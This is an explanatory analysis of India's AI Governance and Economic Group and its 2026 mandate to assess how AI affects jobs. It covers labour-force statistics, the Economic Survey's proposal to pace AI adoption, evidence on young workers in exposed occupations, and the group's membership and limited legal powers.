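# How India's AI Governance and Economic Group is to assess and soften AI's effects on jobs

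## The April 2026 order and the labour market it concerns

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is a committee of ministers and senior officials that coordinates the Indian government's policy on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created it by an order of 13 April 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, approved the order and chairs the group. Much of the group's work is typical of such a body, such as studying risks and finding gaps in the law. Its economic task is less usual. It must predict which Indian jobs AI will affect and draw up plans for the people who hold them.

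The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology founded the group through *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a short office memorandum, which is an administrative document and not a law. It lists ten seats and nine terms of reference, or tasks, but sets no deadline, budget or duty to report. The government announced the group three days later, in a statement carried in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, and soon after named an advisory panel, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC).

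According to that statement, the group carries out the recommendations of two earlier documents. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines had called for a body above the individual ministries. The Economic Survey, the Finance Ministry's yearly report on the economy, had proposed an "AI Economic Council" in January 2026 to match the pace of AI adoption to the labour market. The order merges the two ideas, so a single committee deals with both legal amendments and call-centre jobs.

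Six of the nine terms concern governance in general. The group is to:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators;
- review how the state holds firms to local law, and issue guidelines on it;
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance, public and private;
- promote responsible innovation and useful deployment in key sectors;
- study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws;
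- develop India's position and strategy on AI governance.

Under this arrangement, the regulators keep their "domain-specific roles", according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. So the banking regulator, for instance, would still supervise how banks use AI.

### The three tasks on jobs

The remaining three terms are about work. One requires the group to write a roadmap with industry and other stakeholders for deploying AI in India over the next decade. The roadmap must assess the "job profiles affected", the "geographical concentration of impacts", and the "extent of automation and augmentation", meaning how far AI will replace workers or help them. The order does not define a job profile. It could be as broad as "customer service" or as narrow as night-shift phone support for one foreign bank, and the number of jobs counted as affected will depend a good deal on the definition.

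The group must also sort uses of AI by readiness into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". One test of readiness is "capacity for labour adjustment", which presumably means how well the affected workers could move into other work. A use of AI could therefore be technically sound and legal but still be deferred because too many workers would be unable to find other jobs.

The group is also to "assess the labour market impacts of AI adoption in advance" and to develop mitigation strategies and transition plans. A transition plan moves affected workers into other work through training, income support, job matching or new duties. The plans must "account for informality, skill diversity and regional variations", so the group cannot copy a scheme from a country where most workers have a contract and a payslip.

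The order lists these as separate items and gives no sequence, but they make most sense as one process. The group would first identify the exposed jobs, then find out where the workers in them live, then judge whether a given use of AI is ready, and then plan support for the workers it affects. Each step depends on the one before it. For example, the group can't judge a town's capacity for labour adjustment without knowing how many of its people do the exposed work. The last step also affects the one before, because a good transition plan gives a town more capacity to adjust, and a use of AI that belonged under "defer" might then move to "pilot".

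Acting "in advance" will be hard because, in the technology industry at least, the first round of AI adoption came before the order, and the group can only get ahead of the next. *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), from the industry's trade association, Nasscom, appeared seven weeks before the order. It put the industry's revenue from AI at $10–12 billion or more for the fiscal year ending in March 2026, and counted over two million employees with some training in AI.

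### One call-centre job, taken apart

Debates about AI and jobs often go wrong because people use one word for several different things. One worker's shift is enough to show the differences. A woman who answers the phone for a bank might spend four hours of an eight-hour shift on routine questions, such as a balance or a lost card, and one hour typing up her calls. She might spend another two hours on disputed charges, searching the records and deciding what the bank should refund, and the last hour coaching new colleagues.

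**Exposure** is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose AI could handle the routine questions and the typing, and speed up the disputes by finding the records for her. Measured by time, seven of her eight hours, or 88%, are then exposed. This figure measures what AI could do with her tasks, not her chance of losing her job, though readers often confuse the two.

**Automation** is AI doing a task in place of a worker. If the bank installs a voice system that answers the routine questions and writes up the calls, it has automated work that takes up five of her eight hours.

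**Augmentation** is AI helping a worker who still does the task. In the disputes, the software pulls up the account history and suggests a refund, and she decides. If she accepts the suggested refund nearly every time, the bank may one day let the software decide, and those two hours of work would then be automated. A ten-year roadmap has to allow for such shifts between augmentation and automation.

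**Displacement** occurs when workers lose their jobs, or employers do not hire them, because AI has automated their tasks. Suppose the call centre employs a hundred women on the same shift, who together work 800 hours a day, and automation takes away 500 of those hours. With the same number of calls, the remaining 300 hours would occupy 37 or 38 people, or fewer if the disputes go faster. The bank could dismiss about sixty. It could also keep everyone but stop replacing those who leave, which is displacement too, although no one is dismissed and the people affected never worked there. Or it could keep all hundred and use the freed hours to offer phone service in more languages, to customers who had none. The exposure figure is 88% in all three cases.

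The group can therefore use exposure to decide where to look, but the outcome depends on what employers do next and on how demand responds. Jobs that survive may also change. AI could automate beginners' routine tasks and change their responsibilities without eliminating the whole role, according to a white paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, reported in webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). A new recruit would start on the routine questions in the example.

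### Who works in India, and at what

The woman at the bank earns a salary, works in services, and has an employer large enough to buy a voice system. Most Indian workers differ from her in at least one of these ways.

The main source is the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS), the official household survey of employment. The 2025 edition covered about 270,000 households with 1.15 million people. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026) gives an average of 616 million people aged 15 and over at work during the year, 416 million men and 200 million women. The table divides these workers by sector and, separately, by type of employment. The shares for industry and services are sums of the office's narrower categories, and the head counts are the shares multiplied by the total number of workers.

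| Division | Group | Share of workers, 2025 | People (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sector | Farming | 43.0% | 265 million |
| | Industry, with mining and construction | 25.1% | 155 million |
| | Services | 31.8% | 196 million |
| By type of employment | Self-employed | 56.2% | 346 million |
| | Regular wage or salary | 23.6% | 145 million |
| | Casual labour | 20.2% | 124 million |

"Industry" here includes manufacturing, which employs 12.1% of workers, and construction, which employs 12.0%. Farming's share was 44.8% in 2024, but the office redesigned its sample in January 2025 and warns that the new estimates may not be strictly comparable with the old. A difference of one or two percentage points between the old and new estimates is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

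Employers are mostly small. *How India Works Today* (2026), a study by the State Bank of India's research department, used the individual records of the same survey and found that 38.4% of all workers are in non-farm enterprises with fewer than ten people, and 13.7% are in those with twenty or more. A transition plan that relied on these larger employers to retrain their staff would reach about one worker in seven.

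Informality is the other major difference from richer countries. An informal worker is one who gets no social security or employment benefits from an employer. In a summary of the SBI study, *Is India creating enough quality jobs beyond agriculture and informal work?* (Das, 2026) notes that such jobs often lack a written contract or paid leave. The national share of informal workers depends on the definition, but three quarters to four fifths is a reasonable estimate. The self-employed and casual labourers make up 76% of workers, and hardly any of them have an employer who provides benefits. Some salaried workers also lack benefits. SBI Research put the informal share at 82% in Punjab, the highest of any state, so the national share can be no higher than that on its definition.

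SBI Research estimates that only about 42% of informal workers are in farming, with another 17% in trade and hotels. The official survey of unincorporated non-farm businesses, which includes small shops and workshops, found 79.2 million establishments in 2025, Outlook Money reported. AI could reach many of these businesses, if only through a phone.

### Unemployment, and why there are two rates

India's unemployment rate was 3.1% in 2025. The rate for July–September 2026, the latest quarter, was 5.1%, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s quarterly unemployment falls as rural work participation rises* (2026). The two rates measure different things, so the higher figure does not reflect a two-thirds jump in joblessness as AI spread.

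The annual figure uses "usual status". The interviewer asks about the past 365 days and records the activity that took up most of the person's time. Anyone who did some economic activity for at least 30 days also counts as a worker. The quarterly figure uses "current weekly status", which covers only the past seven days. A farm labourer who works at sowing and harvest and looks for work in between therefore counts as a worker in the annual figure, but as unemployed in the quarterly figure if the survey covers a slack week.

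The size of the workforce also depends on the measure used. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Quarterly Bulletin April–June, 2026* (2026) reports 566 million people at work on the weekly measure, 50 million fewer than the annual figure for 2025. Women make up 36 million of that gap, probably because more of their work is seasonal or done alongside housework. Comparisons over time therefore have to use a single series. In the weekly series, the unemployment rate fell from 5.4% in April–June 2026 to 5.1% in the following quarter, when it was 4.3% in rural areas and 6.8% in cities. EconoTimes' *India’s October Jobless Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (2026) reported a monthly rate of 4.9% for October.

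Unemployment is much higher among the young. On the annual measure, the rate for people aged 15 to 29 was 9.9% in 2025, and 13.6% in the cities. A quarter of everyone in that age group was not in employment, education or training. Among people of all ages with at least secondary schooling, the unemployment rate was 6.5%, twice the national average. Dugar and Susanthika (2026), in *How to Read India's Latest Unemployment Rate?*, explain the pattern by who can afford to wait for a suitable job. Graduates whose families can support them hold out for one and are counted as unemployed in the meantime, while poor people with no savings take whatever work there is.

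SBI Research thinks the youth unemployment rate is misleading because many people under 30 are still studying. It prefers the rate for those over 30, which it estimates at 2.3% for urban men and under 1% for rural men. But the youth rate already excludes students who are neither seeking nor available for work, which weakens this objection. A committee on AI also has reason to watch the young closely, since employers who automate routine tasks can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

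### The technology workforce

The jobs that come up most often in India's debate about AI are in software and outsourcing. Nasscom estimated the industry's revenue at $315 billion for fiscal 2026, including $246 billion from exports and $59 billion from business process management, which includes call centres and back-office work. Its headcount was expected to reach 5.95 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. That is only about 1% of all Indian workers.

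The industry was still growing when MeitY issued the order. It expected to add 135,000 jobs in the year, a rise of 2.3%, about the same as the year before, while revenue grew by 6.1%. Total headcount therefore shows no sign of mass displacement up to early 2026. But Rajesh Nambiar, Nasscom's president, said that campus hiring of new graduates had "come down significantly". Weak demand could explain that decline as well as AI could, and the two effects are hard to separate using totals like these.

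The size of the industry also limits what national statistics can show. If all 5.95 million workers lost their jobs and kept looking for others, India's annual unemployment rate would rise from 3.1% to about 4%. If one in ten did, the rate would rise by a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from sampling error and normal economic fluctuations. Many would not be counted as unemployed, because they would help in a family shop or start selling something, which counts as self-employment. Their loss would then be in earnings. In 2025, women in regular salaried work earned an average of 18,353 rupees a month, while self-employed women earned 6,374.

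## How the Economic Survey led to the jobs mandate

Six of the AIGEG's nine tasks are general and follow MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines, while the three on jobs follow the Economic Survey, in places almost word for word. MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to *Summary of India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) by DSCI, an industry body for data security. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman tabled the Survey in Parliament on 29 January 2026, according to Bhanote's *Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026), a summary from the research institute PRS.

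### The Guidelines of November 2025

A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) for MeitY after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public submissions. The guidelines recommended an "AI Governance Group", a small, permanent body to coordinate policy across all ministries, with the TPEC to advise it. MeitY later copied the group's five suggested "key functions" into the order as general terms. The sixth general term, on India's position and strategy, comes from the sentence in the guidelines that introduces the group.

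The committee said very little about jobs. Its list of AI risks covers malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and national security threats, but not job loss. Among these risks, employment comes up only under bias, where inaccurate data might deprive someone of a job. The committee expected wide adoption of AI to raise productivity and create jobs. It left labour to the AI Safety Institute, a research and testing body, as one of several topics to forecast. The fields of expertise it suggested for the TPEC include engineering, law, public administration and national security, but not labour economics.

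The Guidelines also favour adoption. Their principle of "Innovation over Restraint" puts responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal, and the committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. A group that followed only this advice would have had little reason to restrict a lawful, working use of AI because of its effects on workers.

### The Survey's case for managing the pace

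The Finance Ministry's economists gave that reason in chapter 14 of the Economic Survey 2025-26, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*. A year earlier, in the Economic Survey 2024-25, they had raised AI's effect on entry-level jobs but concentrated on how India should prepare. By January 2026 they could point to actual use. They cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 firms in which 88% used AI in at least one business function, though only 7% of those users had fully deployed it.

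The economists argue that AI raises the marginal productivity of capital relative to labour, which means that an extra rupee spent on software now adds more to output, compared with an extra rupee spent on staff, than it used to. Firms that want to cut costs will therefore shift spending from staff to software. The economists expect this mostly in white-collar services, especially in low-value tasks, where managers may come to see the jobs as redundant.

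Adopting AI that displaces workers can be good business for one firm, but it becomes a problem when many firms do it at once in a country with a great many workers. A company can install software in months, while the people it displaces may need new skills, a new employer and perhaps a new city. If AI spreads quickly, output may rise while workers lose jobs faster than the economy can reabsorb them. The Survey does not estimate the speed of either job loss or reabsorption, so its argument does not establish what pace of adoption would be too fast.

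Delaying AI adoption also carries risks. Firms that hold back to protect jobs may get stuck in what the economists call a "low productivity equilibrium", in which they produce little per worker and so have little to spend on better equipment or higher wages. The economists also worry that foreign companies may no longer need to send work to India, which would badly weaken the IT industry if it adapts too slowly. This second risk limits what any Indian policy on the pace of adoption can do, because the government can ask an Indian bank to wait but has no such influence over a New York bank that replaces its Indian contractor with software.

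The economists conclude that India should adopt AI at a managed pace, so that it augments workers where possible. They warn that the productivity gains from augmentation have a ceiling, after which firms may turn to replacing people. To help reabsorb displaced workers, they propose "earn-and-learn" courses that combine paid work with study from class 11, and a national map of hard-to-fill skilled jobs outside offices, such as nursing, elderly care, advanced metalwork and electrical work. They leave open how many displaced office workers could or would move into such jobs.

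### The study of American services

The chapter's main original evidence for caution is a statistical study of the United States. The economists chose that country because its offices are furthest along in adopting AI, and they expect India's services to follow later. The study covers non-supervisory staff at private firms in professional, business and information services, using monthly data from March 2016 to July 2025.

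They used an autoregressive distributed lag model, a regression that explains current employment by its own past values and by the present and past values of other variables. It separates short-run movements from the long-run level towards which employment tends. The other variables are hourly wages in the sector, the US central bank's interest rate, consumer prices, and real GDP, which is economic output adjusted for inflation.

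Two further terms test for a change when generative AI became widely known. The first is an indicator that equals 0 up to December 2022 and 1 afterwards. The second is an interaction term, which multiplies the indicator by output to measure how much the link between output and employment changed after that date.

The long-run coefficient on the indicator is 9.409 and the one on the interaction is −0.938. Each is about six times its standard error, so within the model chance is an unlikely explanation. The 9.409 means nothing alone, because it is the change in employment that the model would predict if the output variable were zero. The two have to be read together:

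change in long-run employment after 2022 = 9.409 − (0.938 × output)

The change is positive when the output variable is below 10.03 (9.409 ÷ 0.938), zero at that value, and negative above it.

The Survey does not give the units of output, but the model very probably used the natural logarithm of US real GDP in billions of dollars. That GDP was about $22,700 billion in 2023, in 2017 prices, and the logarithm of 22,700 is 10.03. The model's short-run coefficients, 25.74 and −2.572, cancel at nearly the same value, 10.01, which would correspond to a GDP of roughly $22.7 trillion.

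If employment was also expressed in logarithms, as is usual, the coefficients imply modest changes. At the end of 2022, with GDP at about $22.0 trillion, long-run employment in the sector was about 3% above the level the old relationship would have predicted. By mid-2025, with GDP near $23.7 trillion, it was about 4% below the predicted level. Rounding in the published coefficients could move either figure by half a percentage point.

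On the same reading, the economists understate their result when they write that the labour intensity of output has "marginally declined". An interaction of −0.938 would mean that each 1% of output growth now comes with almost one percentage point less employment growth than before. If employment in the sector used to grow by 1.2% for every 1% of output growth, it would now grow by under 0.3%. The economists left out the coefficient on output itself "for brevity", so readers can't tell from the table whether 1.2 is close to the true figure or how much of the earlier link between output and employment remains.

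The study shows a changed relationship, and the economists claim no more than that. Their indicator marks a date, not which firms used AI, so it would also pick up anything else that changed for office work after 2022, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. It switches on within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their staff around it. And because US output grew fairly steadily after 2022, a weaker response to output is hard to distinguish in the data from a slow decline in hiring that began for some unrelated reason.

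The pandemic may also have made the earlier link between output and employment look tighter than it normally is, because both collapsed in 2020 and then recovered together. The economists don't list a variable to account for this.

As a useful check, they also fitted the model to the rest of the private sector and found no clear long-run change there (the indicator's coefficient was 1.90, with a standard error of 1.92). This counts against causes that would have affected the whole economy, such as a general slowdown, but not against causes specific to office work. However, the table reports two negative standard errors, which are impossible, so the result needs to be verified.

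The American sector resembles India's technology industry far more than the farms and small shops where many more Indians work, so the result may apply less to them. Even for the technology industry, the result could mean more Indian jobs or fewer. If American firms met new demand by sending more work to Hyderabad, US employment would respond less to US output and Indian employment would rise. If they met it with software, both countries would have fewer jobs than otherwise. The model cannot distinguish between these two cases. Indian wages are also lower, so replacing a worker saves less money, and firms may wait longer to do it.

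The result suggests that the AIGEG could watch whether hiring in Indian services keeps up with revenue. Nasscom estimates that revenue grew faster than headcount in fiscal 2026, but one year's figures are not enough to tell whether the gap has widened since AI arrived.

### A "minor" difference, and workers aged 22 to 25

The economists balance this study with three reassuring ones. They cite Yale's Budget Lab as finding that AI had caused no discernible disruption in the US labour market, and a paper by Renault as finding that most Danish workers benefit from AI. They also cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), as showing that job prospects in highly exposed occupations differ only in a "minor" way from those in less exposed ones.

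That is a poor summary of the paper. In the first version, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues described the evidence as consistent with a "significant and disproportionate impact on entry-level workers". In the version of 13 November, eleven weeks before the Finance Minister tabled the Survey, they reported a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

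The word "minor" is defensible only for workers of all ages combined. The latest revision of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The economists ranked occupations by how much a language model could help with their tasks and divided them into five groups. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. The difference is small, and the economists say they see no widespread displacement.

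Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as it did in the other groups. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

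The published figures of 13%, 16% and 19% come from two different methods, so they can't be read as a steady worsening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the 13% and 16% from regressions that allow for events affecting a whole firm, while the 19% is the simple comparison above. By that comparison, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

It is still unclear whether AI is the cause. In a summary of their revised paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen list several reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. After they improved their data, the estimates that account for firm-wide hiring also became more sensitive to the choice of method.

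Another objection, that higher interest rates stopped firms from hiring, is easier to answer. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. A literature review, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. The American gap seems real, at least among ADP's clients, but economists dispute its cause.

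None of this supports the word "minor", which hides the effect on young people, whose unemployment rate in India is already well above average. The rest of the Survey's chapter fits the Stanford findings better than its summary of them does. In their proposals on education, the Finance Ministry's economists write that AI already outperforms educated entry-level workers, and they cite research suggesting that it may raise demand for experienced ones. The American data apply less well to India because few of the firms covered have under ten employees, while most Indian employers are small.

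### The proposed AI Economic Council

To manage the pace, the economists proposed an AI Economic Council, "separate from the Governance Council", by which they presumably meant MeitY's proposed Governance Group. They described calibrating the speed of adoption as one of its most urgent responsibilities and gave it five principles:

- AI should serve human welfare, and every major deployment or policy proposal must show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit.
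- Policy must fit India's labour market, with assessments of the impact on workers beforehand and plans for mitigation and transition built in.
- Sequence matters more than speed, so adoption should keep step with institutions and the supply of skills.
- Skill policy must have equal standing with technology policy.
- Ethical limits must be strict, particularly on surveillance, the monitoring of workers, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions.

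The first principle is the most demanding. Under the council, if the voice system in the earlier example counted as a major project, the bank would have had to show before installing it that the gains to customers and the economy outweighed the loss of work. But the economists did not define "major", or say who would judge the evidence and how to weigh benefits such as shorter queues against lost salaries.

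The chapter is also vague about the council's powers. The council "may be empowered" to classify uses of AI, but the chapter gives it no members, budget or legal basis. The closing roadmap fits awkwardly with the urgency of pacing. It starts with "already announced institutions", then builds capacity, and leaves binding rules until last. It lists labour market adaptation among the long-term goals. MeitY's group was already planned and the council was a new proposal, which may have made it easier to fold the council into the group.

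### What MeitY copied, softened and dropped

The table sets the economists' proposals beside the terms that MeitY wrote into the order.

| Economic Survey 2025-26 | Order of April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the pace of AI adoption | No such task | Dropped |
| Ten-year roadmap with private firms | Ten-year roadmap with "industry and other stakeholders" | Copied and widened |
| Profile of jobs affected | "Job profiles affected" | Copied |
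| Places where displacement will be most concentrated | "Geographical concentration of impacts" | Softened |
| "Magnitude of jobs" automated and augmented | "Extent of automation and augmentation" | Softened |
| Classes of "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer" | Categories "such as" "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" | Copied, with more latitude |
| Readiness in data, skills, law and labour adjustment | The same four tests | Copied |
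| Labour impact assessments beforehand | Assessment "in advance" | Copied |
| Account for informality, skills, regions and limited safety nets | Account for informality, skills and regions | Safety nets dropped |
| Proof of net benefit from each major deployment | No such requirement | Dropped |
| Equal standing for skill policy | Skills as a test of readiness | Mostly dropped |
| Strict limits on worker monitoring and other abuses | No specific limits | Dropped |
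| Transparency reports and product registration to track deployment | No such requirement | Dropped |

Some of these changes are probably just editing. "Deploy" means much the same as "deploy now", and "other stakeholders" could even help workers, since it can include unions and state governments.

The switch from "displacement" to "impacts" matters more. A study of displacement has to estimate where people will lose work, while one of impacts could report that Bengaluru will see both new AI jobs and fewer support jobs without giving a net figure. "Extent" is also looser than "magnitude of jobs", because the AIGEG could express it as a share of tasks without counting workers.

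MeitY also dropped the explicit task of pacing adoption but kept the category "defer". The AIGEG can therefore recommend that a use of AI should wait, but it has no general instruction to match the pace of adoption to the labour market. Whether it should slow adoption at all is a separate dispute.

The omission of safety nets from the order may prove just as important. The economists said policy had to account for the weakness of these safety nets, the item on their list that most directly implies public spending. Without such support, many informal workers could not afford to retrain. The order still requires transition plans, which could include income support, but MeitY no longer tells the group to plan for the lack of it.

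The economists wanted registration and transparency reports so that officials could track how fast firms were deploying AI, but both were dropped. The AIGEG has to assess effects in advance, and its terms provide no such source of information, so it will probably depend on what companies choose to tell it.

MeitY's largest change was to have one body instead of two. On 15 February 2026, PIB, the government's press office, still described the original plan in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which listed a Governance Group, the TPEC and the AI Safety Institute as the new institutions. Two months later, the order gave the Governance Group the economic tasks and added "Economic" to its name. The official background, in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, credits the Survey with identifying the need for a "coordinating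 authority" that could align AI with "labour realities", but gives no reason for abandoning the separate council.

The merger is defensible because two bodies could have given firms contradictory advice, and ministers might not have read the reports of a separate council of economists. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also gave the Chief Economic Adviser, under whom the Finance Ministry prepares the Survey, a seat on the AIGEG, so at least one member is likely to argue for pacing.

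But the merger also makes the same minister responsible for both promoting and restraining AI. According to the Guidelines, MeitY's role is to promote AI innovation and adoption, and its minister now chairs the group that decides which uses to defer. Ravindran's committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, and seats for regulators such as the central bank and the competition authority. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the regulators' absence as a notable gap. If the AIGEG wanted banks to postpone a use of AI, it would probably need the central bank to enforce the delay.

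Before the merger, the economists had asked for plans that reflect informality, skills and region, and MeitY copied those three into the order. Neither list includes age, although the Stanford paper that the economists cited for reassurance found the damage among workers aged 22 to 25.

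## Who carries out the assessment and what it has produced

The group's ten members must assess AI's effects on jobs based on the order's brief lines on informality, skills and region. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed their posts in the order, and the copy on Vikaspedia, a government information portal, gives the same list. The order doesn't assign duties to individual members, so the right-hand column of the table is inferred from what each office normally does.

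| Seat | What it could bring to a jobs assessment |
|---|---|
| Minister of Electronics and IT (chair) | Political weight and access to the technology industry |
| Minister of State in the same ministry (vice-chair) | A second minister to keep the work moving |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | A judgement of what AI can do now and may soon do |
| Chief Economic Adviser | Labour economics, and the Economic Survey's case for pacing adoption |
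| Chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | Research staff and working links with the states |
| Secretary, Telecommunications | Knowledge of which districts have the networks that AI services need |
| Secretary, Economic Affairs | The budget, and so the money for a transition plan |
| Secretary, Science and Technology | Research grants, which could pay for studies of AI at work |
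| Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat | Little that bears directly on jobs |
| Secretary, MeitY (convener) | Staff, the agenda and contact with AI companies |

MeitY holds three of the ten seats. The Finance Ministry holds two, which matter most for this task because the Chief Economic Adviser understands the problem and the Secretary for Economic Affairs can help pay for a response.

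These offices have worried about job losses for some time. Inc42's *Labour Ministry Constitutes Taskforce To Study Impact Of AI* reports that the MeitY secretary, S. Krishnan, expressed concern about them in May 2024. The Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, then warned of "huge dislocations" that could be more serious for India than for other countries.

### The missing seats

The labour, skills and statistics ministries have no seat on the group. No state government, trade union or employer has one either. All of them have powers or information that the group will need. The statistics ministry's National Statistics Office, for example, runs the Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS).

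The labour ministry administers the four labour codes that replaced 29 older laws, and runs the National Career Service, an online portal for vacancies and job-seekers. It also oversees the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which runs a retirement scheme that larger employers and their staff pay into every month. The fund's records show who has joined or left a payroll and how old they are, so they are probably the nearest Indian equivalent of the ADP records used in the Stanford study. The AIGEG should start with these records if it wants to know whether Indian firms are hiring fewer people in their early twenties.

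The skills ministry runs the main national scheme of short training courses, so a plan to retrain call-centre staff would depend on it. The states share power over labour law with the central government and run most of the public industrial training institutes. MeitY has already had to rely on the states to find sites for AI training labs in smaller cities. It asked all 36 states and union territories to nominate institutes and polytechnics, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

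Employers, workers and unions have information that household surveys don't capture. Employers know what software they plan to install and which posts they will leave empty, while workers and their unions know which tasks the software has already taken over and how often a clerk still has to correct it.

One argument for keeping the group small is that ten people can meet and reach a decision, which would be harder for a body with every interested ministry and 36 regional governments. Members can also consult anyone they like, and they must consult others for the ten-year roadmap. But a ministry that is only consulted can answer only the questions it receives, so it can't raise a problem nobody else has noticed or object before the group decides, as a member can.

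In September 2026 the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, called for "meaningful social dialogue" between employers and workers as technology changes their work, as reported in Business Standard's *Labour Minister Mandaviya calls for continuous reskilling amid AI boom* (2026). The AIGEG's members include neither the minister nor representatives of employers or workers.

### The expert committee

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee could have filled some of these gaps. MeitY created this standing body on 13 April 2026, the same day as the group, and announced it on 18 April. The group sets the strategic direction and the committee supplies expertise, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

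MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six seats. The MeitY secretary chairs the committee. Two members are academics: Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who led the work on the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent Nasscom, DSCI and MAIT, the association of computer hardware manufacturers.

Both academics are computer scientists, not labour economists. The order does not name the three associations' representatives, so one of them could be an economist, but nothing requires it.

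The committee's six tasks also have little to do with the labour market. It is to provide expertise to the group, brief it on matters of national importance, report on new AI capabilities, identify risks and gaps in regulation, follow developments abroad, and advise on diplomacy. The order also uses the parent body's old name, the "AI Governance Group", so MeitY probably copied the committee's tasks from the earlier plan and didn't adjust them when the group was given responsibility for jobs.

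To estimate jobs' exposure to AI, the AIGEG has to know what AI can do, and this committee is well placed to tell it. The AIGEG also has to know what a bank clerk in Indore or a textile inspector in Tiruppur does all day, and it will have to get that information elsewhere.

Nasscom, which holds one of the three industry seats, has some of the best figures on technology employment in India. But its members sell automation and employ many of the people it may displace, so they have reason to prefer a reassuring account of automation and its effects on workers. A second industry seat belongs to DSCI, a Nasscom offshoot. No workers' organisation is there to question Nasscom's figures. The MeitY secretary both chairs the committee and convenes the group, so the same official oversees the committee's advice and the agenda of the group meeting that receives it.

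### What the group can order

MeitY set up the AIGEG through an office memorandum that cites no statute. Such a memorandum can organise the government's own work, but only an Act of Parliament or rules made under one can impose duties on a private company.

In the earlier example, the AIGEG could ask the bank how many agents the new voice system would replace, but the bank could decline to answer. The bank could also install the system even if the group put it under "defer", unless its regulator stepped in. To compel firms to report, the government would have to use a law such as the Collection of Statistics Act of 2008, which allows ministries to require information from businesses.

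The group has more influence inside the government, but the order does not let it overrule a ministry. If the labour ministry refused to share its data or the skills ministry disliked a training plan, the dispute would ordinarily go to the Cabinet. The strongest powers the order gives the group are to "coordinate", "oversee" and "issue guidelines", and these appear in its general terms. Its tasks on jobs are to assess, classify and develop.

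Some members have binding powers of their own. MeitY makes rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, as it did for online platforms in 2021, but that law deals with computers and online content and is poorly suited to regulating dismissals. The Department of Economic Affairs can find money in the budget. Vaishnaw is also the railways minister, IAPP notes, and the railways are among the country's largest employers. He could apply a "defer" decision there without a new law, so the group's classification may have the most effect in the public sector.

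The informal legal basis has the advantage of making the group easy to change. MeitY could add a seat for the labour ministry with another memorandum, without going to Parliament, but it could also abolish the group in the same way.

### Other bodies with a similar task

Another official body took up this subject before the AIGEG. In July 2024 the labour secretary, Sumita Dawra, told a meeting of employers that the government had set up a taskforce on AI and the future of work, and that the area needed more research, Inc42 reported. No report from the taskforce could be found.

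In December 2025 Vikramjit Singh Sahney, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked the Ministry of Labour and Employment whether the government had conducted or planned a study of job losses from AI. The ministry's reply, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2025), mentions neither a study nor the taskforce. It gives enrolment figures for training courses and a Nasscom forecast that the number of AI professionals in India would grow from 600,000–650,000 to more than 1.25 million by 2027. The ministry repeated the forecast to Parliament in February 2026, according to Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (February 12, 2026)* (2026).

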